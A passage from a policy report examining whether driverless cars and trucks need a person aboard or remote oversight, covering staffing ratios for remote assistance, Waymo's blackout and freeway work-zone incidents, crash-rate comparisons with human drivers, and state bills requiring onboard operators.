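| 28 | 107 | 46% | 10 seconds |
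| 30 | 100 | 25% | 6 seconds |
| 32 | 94 | 13% | 4 seconds |
| 33 | 91 | 9% | 4 seconds |

A few spare workers greatly reduce waiting at little cost. Going from 32 workers to 33 cuts the share of requests that wait from about one in eight to about one in eleven, and adds about 0.15 cents to the cost of each paid mile.

Small fleets can't reach such high ratios. A fleet of 120 cars making requests at the same rate would keep one worker busy on average, but the company would need three on duty to limit the share of requests that wait to 9%. That is 40 cars per worker instead of 91. A town with five shuttles needs at least one person on duty whenever they run, so each person can oversee at most five vehicles unless the town shares a control room with others.

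Long tasks further reduce the number of vehicles one person can oversee, because a remote driver is busy for as long as the vehicle is moving under remote control. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven trucks and found that one driver for every two trucks was enough to keep average waits below 20 minutes. This ratio was possible only because the trucks sat idle between trips.

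Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, wrote in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. This was a few weeks after the crash that led to the end of Cruise's service. The company told CNBC that a car sent a request for help every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

If each car needs help 2% to 4% of the time, one worker could serve at most 25 to 50 cars, working nonstop. Cruise's ratio left its assistants idle 20% to 70% of the time, which is a reasonable margin for a fleet of a few hundred cars. Vogt argued that reducing requests further would save little money. The oversight formula partly supports this. At 20 cars per worker, oversight costs about 23 cents a paid mile, and doubling the number of cars per worker would save 11 cents.

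### When every car asks at once

The call-center formula assumes that cars need help independently of one another, but a storm, a power cut or a faulty software update can leave hundreds needing it at once. Suppose such an event raises the request rate in the example sixfold, to 18,000 an hour, which is enough to keep 150 people fully busy. The 32 workers can answer only 3,840 an hour, so the queue grows by 236 requests a minute for as long as the event lasts.

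In this simple model, the queue grows without limit. In reality, a stopped car does not send new requests while it waits, so the queue would eventually level off, with about 640 cars moving and the other 2,360 waiting an average of 37 minutes for an answer. With 70 workers on duty, the average wait would still be about 11 minutes.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied a milder form of this problem in *Beyond Safety Drivers*. In their model, software simulates several situations that a car may soon face and sends them all to remote workers in advance, so a single request can occupy many people at once. Such bursts require more spare staff than the same amount of work arriving evenly. The researchers still found remote centers substantially more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

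This problem occurred on a large scale in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests came faster than the agents could answer, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

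The cars had operated fairly well at first. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the power cut lasted into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Local News Matters wrote that more than 1,500 cars became inoperable. That seems too many, since Waymo had about 2,500 cars across five markets, so the figure may count stops rather than cars.

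The backlog also affected emergency dispatchers. One 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The head of San Francisco's emergency department said dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. In a filing with the state regulator, the city described three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response.

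Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars in the right order, which is hard when remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Responding to one car faster doesn't help if the car in front is still waiting for a response.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are not entirely separate, because the software determined when the cars requested confirmation. Waymo said it had adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

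Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. The company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also promised better emergency plans and more training for first responders.

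Hiring enough people for the worst day would have been more expensive. In the example, keeping 160 workers on duty at all times instead of 33 would raise the cost of oversight from 5 to 24 cents a paid mile, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. However, Waymo's solution removes a human check at intersections where the company once thought one was worthwhile. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the agents used to correct the cars, which Waymo has not disclosed.

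A fix for dark signals also doesn't help with other citywide events. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November the company paused its service in the city again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

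Remote staff can't recharge a stranded car or push it out of the way. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the city and Waymo agreed at the hearing on the power cut that they relied too much on first responders to move disabled vehicles. A company therefore needs enough roadside crews for days when many vehicles are stranded, as well as enough remote staff. A rule about the oversight ratio would not ensure that it has those crews.

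### Why shuttle pilots kept an attendant

Most early pilots of driverless shuttles had an attendant aboard, partly because the vehicles typically followed a programmed path and stopped when something blocked it. A badly parked van could be enough to require the attendant's help. Many low-speed shuttles have no steering wheel or pedals. Goodall describes a backup driver, sometimes called a conductor, who steers with a handheld device like a video game controller when the ADS cannot continue.

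Attendants also look after passengers. They put out the ramp, help secure wheelchairs, check fares, answer questions and deal with anyone who is ill or threatening others. Federal accessibility rules require American transit agencies to have staff help disabled passengers with ramps and wheelchair restraints when they need it. A phone app can collect fares and a motor can lower a ramp, but a person is usually needed to fasten a wheelchair to the floor.

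Even a slow shuttle can hurt its passengers without hitting anything. In February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile braked suddenly at about 7 miles per hour in Columbus, Ohio, and a passenger fell from her seat. NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 of the company's shuttles in ten states. The attendant could not prevent the fall, but attendants can ask passengers to sit down and fasten their belts, and can help anyone who is hurt.

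Keeping the attendant removes most of the financial reason for automating a small vehicle. *The Impact of Shared Autonomous Vehicles in Microtransit Systems* (2026), a study of on-demand shuttles in Atlanta, estimates that a six-seat minivan shuttle costs $35 to $50 an hour to run. If a shuttle costs $45 an hour, including $25 for the attendant, and carries five passengers an hour, each trip costs $9, of which $5 pays for the attendant. By comparison, the fare on MARTA, Atlanta's transit system, is $2.50.

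Replacing the attendant with a remote worker who costs $45 an hour would save $3.20 a trip if the worker oversees five shuttles, and almost $4.80 if the worker oversees 40. If the attendant stays, the agency saves nothing on labor and also has to pay for the automated driving system, like the owner of an automated truck with an operator in the cab.

The same wage matters much less on a large bus. If 40 people board in an hour, a $25 attendant costs each of them 63 cents. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues found that automation and electric propulsion would cut costs in San Francisco by 44% for buses and 77% for taxis. An attendant requirement would therefore be easiest to afford on big buses and hardest on the small shuttles that could serve quiet neighborhoods.

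An agency might not need an attendant on every trip. Passengers tell an on-demand service where they want to go before the trip starts. P3's *Application scenarios for autonomous transportation* (2025) describes KelRide, a pilot in the Bavarian district of Kelheim in which passengers booked rides between 45 virtual stops. A service like this could ask passengers whether they need help when they book, and send an attendant only to those who do. If one trip in ten needed an attendant for half an hour, including travel, attendants would cost an average of $1.25 a trip instead of $5.

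## What the crash record shows with and without a person aboard

Waymo's cars, with nobody in the driver's seat, crash much less often than human drivers on city streets. There is far less evidence about freeways and trucks, and very little about how many more crashes a person aboard would prevent.

### How researchers compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. To compare driverless cars with human drivers fairly, researchers have to count the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

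Raw crash totals make driverless cars look worse than they are, because their crashes are reported more fully than those of human drivers. NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and until June 2025 it covered almost any contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above about $1,000, and many don't report even those. Federal researchers estimate that more than half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, go unreported to police.

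One solution is to count only crashes that rarely go unreported, such as those that set off an airbag. Another is to raise the human crash rate to account for unreported crashes. For its injury comparison, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by 47%. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%.

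The crash rate for human drivers also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right benchmark. Using the first would make a fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should in comparison with human drivers.

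Human crash rates also vary widely from place to place. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day because public mileage data are annual averages.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. Most of the counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals, which account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

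| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The result for serious injuries is the least certain because it depends on only three crashes.

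These figures continue a series of peer-reviewed papers by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes two of them. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest data show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that type where human drivers would have had 404.

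Waymo has reduced rear-end crashes much less. Its cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes, out of 183 injury crashes in total, compared with 169 rear-end injury crashes expected from human drivers. In most of the 88, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Jang studied the more severe rear-end crashes of several companies and found that automated vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. An onboard operator can do little about a car coming from behind, so perhaps could not help with close to half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

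The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer. Liability claims depend partly on fault, so they reflect the crashes Waymo caused better than a simple crash count does.

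Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did the most independent study. They read company crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. At least two of the three authors had to agree on each case, or all three settled it by discussion. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles.

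That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its rate was 4% higher. The overall reduction is smaller than Waymo's headline figures because the study includes less severe crashes. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

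### Objections to the robotaxi figures

An empty car has no occupants to injure, and robotaxis often drive empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. In a sample of the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 44% of those with a passenger aboard and 14% of those without one. For human drivers' crashes, the figure was 66%. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap in injury rates per crash between automated and human-driven vehicles.

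Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It also says that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer. Even if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as the crashes with passengers in Jang's data, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still roughly 72% fewer than expected. An onboard operator would also be one more person who could get hurt in a crash.

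The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober professional might do considerably better than that benchmark. Waymo says it can't reliably compare its cars with sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. Swiss Re's comparison with newer cars doesn't solve this problem, since people also drive new cars drunk. The problem matters less for deciding whether to put a person in a driverless car, because the relevant comparison there is between the same car with and without a person.

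Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The cities in the data have little snow. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. Its analysis leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little, so it provides almost no evidence of how safely an automated vehicle drives at 65 mph.

Crash counts also omit dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. The companies' recall filings include examples of it, which are much more useful than crash counts for judging what a person aboard could do.

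### Why trucks can't yet show a lower death rate

*Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reported that Aurora had driven 250,000 driverless miles without an incident by early 2026. Aurora usually counts only collisions that it attributes to its own system, a narrower measure than Waymo's. Neither Kodiak nor Volvo had begun driverless long-haul service by September. Kodiak's driverless trucks have hauled sand on industrial roads in West Texas, but those miles are weak evidence about safety on public highways.

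The crash record for driverless trucks is tiny. Waymo has driven about a thousand times as far as Aurora had by early 2026. Aurora's total has grown since then, but with only 25 trucks operating in late July, it probably hadn't passed a few million miles by the fall.

In the early 2020s, about 1.7 large trucks were involved in a fatal crash for every 100 million miles large trucks traveled, according to federal figures. At that rate, a fleet of ordinary trucks would have a more than 99% chance of matching Aurora's record of 250,000 miles without a fatal crash.

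If *r* is the human rate per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous driverless fleet has no fatal crash in *N* miles is

*P = e⁻ʳᴺ*

This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. A developer would therefore need to drive about 176 million miles without a fatal crash, whoever was at fault, before it could claim a lower rate with the usual 95% confidence.

That calculation assumes no fatal crashes, but even a much safer truck will sometimes be in one, perhaps because a drunk driver hits it head-on. The next table shows how many miles a developer's trucks would need to drive for about an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement. It assumes a fleet of 200 trucks, the number Aurora expects by the end of 2026, each covering 225,000 miles a year.

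| Actual fatal-crash rate | Miles needed | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% below human trucks | 370 million | 8 years |
| 50% below | 1.1 billion | 25 years |
| 20% below | 8 billion | 180 years |

Over the distance in the middle row, human-driven trucks would have about 19 fatal crashes, and the developer could claim a lower rate if its trucks had 12 or fewer. A fleet of 2,000 trucks could cover that distance in two and a half years. The human rate also includes trucks on city streets and rural two-lane roads. Interstates are safer, so a fair test of the El Paso truck would need more miles.

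Evidence about injury crashes should come much sooner than evidence about fatal ones, because injury crashes are about 20 times as common. Roughly 35 large trucks are in an injury crash for every 100 million miles driven. A developer whose trucks had half that rate could probably show it after about 55 million miles, which 200 trucks would drive in a little over a year. A good injury record would be useful evidence, but it would not rule out rare crashes in which a heavy truck kills several people at once.

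Outsiders can make these calculations only if companies publish their mileage. IIHS notes that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, while federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles.

### What the person adds

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment that randomly assigns the same cars, with the same software, to run with or without an onboard operator. Existing comparisons mix the effect of the operator with differences in software, routes and reporting.

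Early data from San Francisco show the problem. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares the city's automated cars with Uber's human drivers:

| Vehicles | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 139 million | 15.5 |
| Automated test cars with safety drivers | 9.2 million | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 1.0 million | 14.1 |
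| Cruise, driverless pilot | 0.46 million | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless commercial service | 0.27 million | 63.9 |

Waymo's driverless cars crashed about as often as supervised ones. But their rate comes from only about 14 crashes, and chance alone could have put it anywhere from roughly 8 to 24 per million miles. Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as supervised cars, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The supervised miles came from several companies, so this comparison doesn't show how often Cruise's cars would have crashed with someone aboard. Still, the gap between the two companies' driverless crash rates suggests that software and operating conditions can matter more than whether a person is present.

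Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who had no steering wheel or pedals. Without published mileage, outsiders have no reliable crash rate to compare with Waymo's. Even a good comparison would not isolate the effect of having the employee aboard, because the two companies use different sensors and software.

Companies testing automated cars in California have had to report disengagements, when a safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or other concern. They covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Disengagements are an imperfect measure of how often a person helped, because a cautious driver takes over sooner and more often than a confident one, and a company can lower its rate by testing on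 easy roads. The reports also don't show whether the car would have crashed without the driver, and they miss failures that the driver didn't notice.

The DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies. They also exclude cars operating under deployment permits, which cover commercial service. The department proposed replacing them with more specific measures, including mileage, traffic violations, immobilized vehicles and certain failures of the driving system. Companies would also report hard braking during tests on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slowing by at least 3 metres per second. These braking reports would show how often a car got into difficulty, whether or not a person intervened.

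A better way to measure the person's contribution is to simulate what the car would have done if nobody had taken over. Waymo did this for a 2020 paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, which covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with safety drivers. The cars had 18 collisions or contacts, and simulations predicted another 29 if the safety drivers had not intervened. By that estimate, safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts, or about one every 210,000 miles. Most of the contacts, actual and simulated, were minor.

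Those were trained drivers supervising 2019 software, and operators in today's cars would have fewer crashes to prevent. Waymo now has 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles. If an onboard operator prevented a quarter of these, the rate would drop to 0.50, or one fewer injury crash for every 6 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would rise from 82% to 87%. The one-quarter figure is an assumption, and the estimate excludes any crashes that an operator might cause by taking over unnecessarily.

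A controlled experiment would need about 260 million miles with an operator and the same number without one to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. Each group would have to drive nearly as far as Waymo's whole driverless fleet had by June 2026, so it is not surprising that no company has tried.

### Failures a person might have prevented

Individual failures can show what an operator might have done, although hindsight makes intervention look easier than it would have been. The judgments in this table assume an onboard operator who is awake and watching the road.

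| Failure | Would an onboard operator probably have helped? | Could a remote worker have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car hits and drags a pedestrian | Not with the first impact, but probably by preventing the dragging | Unlikely in time |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | Yes, by keeping the car still | Yes, if asked and correct |
| Waymo car enters flood water | Probably, by stopping sooner | Only if the car stopped and asked |
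| Robotaxis block emergency crews | Yes, by moving the car | Sometimes, but more slowly |
| Waymo cars enter freeway work zones | Probably, by braking or staying out of the closed lane | Only if the car recognized the problem |

In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but still hit her. It stopped, but its software mistook the collision for a side impact and moved the car toward the curb to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet and making her injuries worse.

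A person aboard would have had almost no time to prevent the first collision. But they would have known the car had hit someone, and would very likely have kept it still until they found her. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash, concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

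The school-bus failures left more time for a person to intervene. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for buses with flashing lights, then drove on too early. An operator could have held the brake until the bus retracted its stop arm. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to software introduced in August 2025. The software used a new method to predict the movements of other vehicles, and sometimes treated the Waymo as blocking the bus and needing to move out of its way. Police issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, but no collisions resulted. Waymo finished installing a correction in November 2025. People can also misjudge school buses, as the wrong answer from a remote agent in Austin showed two months later.

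On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, until it had a permanent fix, kept them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. An attentive operator aboard could probably have braked, since the car had already slowed, but an operator who misjudged the water would have ended up in it.

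A person aboard would be most clearly useful when a stopped car is blocking a fire engine. During the San Francisco power cut, an operator could have driven each waiting car out of the way. Moving a stopped car doesn't require quick reactions, so a roadside worker or a firefighter with a way to move it could do this too, though somewhat later.

### Waymo's entries into freeway work zones

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures.

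Despite those changes, on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognize the work zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On June 8 it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel.

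The new software was supposed to recognize work zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. It began installing the update on June 16 and began returning to freeways on June 25. KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) did not report the return in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles until July 30, so Waymo probably resumed freeway service in stages.

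On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers hold back traffic in all lanes behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reported that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

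California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on November 11, and the order became public on November 17. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred in the Route 101 incident. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company also paused freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order doesn't apply, to "evaluate our performance."

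An attentive operator could probably have prevented many of these entries. At 65 mph, an operator who sees a row of cones 200 metres ahead has about seven seconds to brake or stay out of the closed lane. But the operator has to be watching, and with 13 entries recorded across a large fleet in April and May, any one operator might go years before encountering one.

The incidents are a warning for trucks, which spend most of their time on the kind of road that Waymo's crash statistics leave out. They show that a fleet can have an excellent crash record in cities and still repeatedly fail to handle a common hazard on freeways, even after a recall. Aurora's trucks use different software, so they may not make the same mistake.

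The California order applies to Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and its driverless service on ordinary streets continues. Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that they reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of November 18, the DMV had set no date for a decision.

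## Proposals to keep a person in the vehicle

Unions and some lawmakers want to require a person aboard driverless vehicles from the start, whatever a company's record. California, by contrast, took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways after they had repeatedly entered work zones. Governors have vetoed the state bills to require a person aboard that got furthest. An old federal rule about warning triangles came closer than any other rule to keeping a person in the cab.

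### California's bills

Many American proposals resemble California's Assembly Bill 316, which the legislature passed by wide margins in 2023. It would have banned automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from operating on public roads without a "human safety operator physically present", whether they were being tested or carrying goods or passengers. The operator would have had to be qualified to drive that type of vehicle, and able to monitor it and take over or shut it off.

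The requirement had no fixed end date. The DMV would have reported to the legislature on safety and trucking jobs by January 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. It would also have recommended whether to keep, change or drop the operator requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2023. In his veto message, he called it unnecessary because "existing law provides sufficient authority to create the appropriate regulatory framework." He also told the state's labor agency to look for ways to soften the effect on employment. The DMV's rules at the time banned automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so the bill would have changed nothing on the road at first, but it would have limited what the DMV could permit later.

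The legislature passed a very similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, and Newsom vetoed that too, citing the DMV's work on its own rules. The department had published a draft about a month earlier. The final rules of April 2026 allow heavy trucks to operate with no one on board after a period of testing with a driver.

AB 33, introduced for the 2025 session, would have required a human safety operator aboard any automated vehicle delivering goods directly to a home or business, so it could have covered a small delivery van as well as a tractor-trailer. It was not law when the DMV's truck rules took effect.

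### Other states and cities

Jenkins (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states have been writing their own rules for automated trucks because there are no federal ones. Colorado's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have required someone with a commercial driver's license in the driver's seat of an automated commercial vehicle. Governor Jared Polis vetoed it, arguing that the state already had adequate oversight. Polis and California Governor Gavin Newsom are both Democrats, as were most of the lawmakers who sent them such bills, so the dispute is largely within one party.

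In Massachusetts, the Teamsters backed bills in 2025 to require a human safety operator in automated vehicles. New York's testing law already requires a licensed person in the vehicle. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the following month for lack of support in the legislature. Unlike opponents of driverless cars in California and Colorado, who need a governor to sign a bill, those in New York only have to prevent a change in the law.

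In 2025, members of Boston's city council proposed an ordinance that called for a study of automated vehicles before any commercial service, and for a human safety operator in every vehicle after that.

Four members of the Minneapolis city council drafted a similar ordinance in 2026. It would require companies to get a city license and put a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, in the driver's seat (Timar-Wilcox, 2026, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*). Waymo was testing in the city with a driver in the front seat and hoped to offer rides without one. State legislators had considered rules for automated vehicles earlier in the year but passed none. The council scheduled a public hearing for September 22, and the ordinance would take effect in October 2027 if the council and mayor approved it.

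| Proposal | Vehicles | Person required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | 10,001 pounds or more | Operator qualified for the vehicle | Vetoed |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | 10,001 pounds or more | Operator qualified for the vehicle | Vetoed |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Any delivering goods to a home or business | Human safety operator | Not law as of April 2026 |
| Colorado (2025) | Commercial vehicles | Commercial license holder in the driver's seat | Vetoed |
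| Boston (2025) | All automated vehicles | Human safety operator | Proposed |
| Minneapolis (2026) | Companies' driverless vehicles | Licensed driver in the driver's seat | Proposed, with a hearing set for September 2026 |

### The weight of a truck

A loaded tractor-trailer can legally weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as a car, so at the same speed it has about 20 times the kinetic energy. The Teamsters and their allies argue that a vehicle capable of so much damage should have a person aboard. According to the California Assembly, a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying group, found that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks and 54% very concerned.

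The argument for keeping a person in the vehicle depends on that person catching failures, which a truck's weight makes both more important and harder. At 65 mph, with a jackknifed trailer 150 metres ahead, a car that brakes at 0.8 g can stop in time if its driver starts braking within about 3.3 seconds. A truck's operator has only about two seconds. A truck is also more likely than a car to roll over if the operator swerves instead.

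A truck's weight therefore justifies demanding more of its fallback, but gives little reason to assume that a person should provide it. Backup brakes, a lower speed limit or stronger evidence from the developer would also reduce the risk. In the same poll, 61% said mandatory minimum safety standards would address their concerns, and such standards need not require a person aboard.

### Failures that no test foresaw

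Supporters also argue that developers can test only for failures they have thought of, and that a person can respond to the others. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car with nobody at the wheel hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. NHTSA found that tiny rounding discrepancies had caused a diagnostic check to wrongly flag the car's location as inconsistent. The ADS shut off, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds.

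Safety drivers in test cars take over in 1.14 seconds on average. An attentive operator in the Pony.ai car would have had a little over a second left to steer or brake, enough to make the crash less severe and perhaps avoid it. A remote driver who was not already watching would have reacted too late.

Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall covered only three vehicles. Developers can reasonably argue that one correction protects every car in a fleet, while an operator would have to catch the same fault each time it occurred. But a correction may not work. Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones again in November 2026, after a recall meant to prevent it.

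A person aboard is most useful after a company discovers a serious failure and before it has shown that the repair works. California's DMV allowed Pony.ai to resume testing in 2022 only with a safety driver. The state's new rules formally let the DMV restrict a particular company by requiring a test driver or support person aboard. The company can ask the DMV to lift the restriction once it has data showing that it has dealt with the problem. This puts a person aboard when there is a known reason to watch, but it doesn't guard against the first failure of its kind.

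### Accountability and jobs

A driver who runs a red light can be fined, and one who keeps doing it loses their license. When an empty car breaks a traffic law in California, a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. The California Assembly points out that these notices carry no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV would do with one. Supporters of requiring a person on board can argue that the rule would at least leave one identifiable person responsible.

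The person in the vehicle may not be the right one to blame for a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching her phone, but Uber had weakened the car's other safeguards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because a person with little control over the machine absorbs the blame for its failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

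A legislature can provide accountability directly by attaching fines to the notices or making the company legally the driver. Accountability is separate from the three jobs a person does for the vehicle. An operator who is asleep or looking at a phone can be held responsible, but holding them responsible does not stop the truck.

Protecting employment doesn't depend on any of the three jobs either. The Minneapolis council members were open about this aim in their statement, which warned that "thousands of rideshare drivers and their families could begin to lose income" and also raised concerns about traffic safety. An ordinance that requires a paid driver in each car protects employment whether or not the driver ever prevents a crash. The two aims can require different rules over time, because a safety rule ought to become less necessary as the cars improve, while a rule that protected jobs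 would have to remain.

### The case against an onboard rule

According to Jenkins, developers and trucking companies argue that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers. Evidence for a general shortage is weak, and no truck fleet has yet driven far enough to show a lower death rate. The developers and companies have better arguments that an idle operator is a poor monitor and that paying an operator removes most of the reason to automate.

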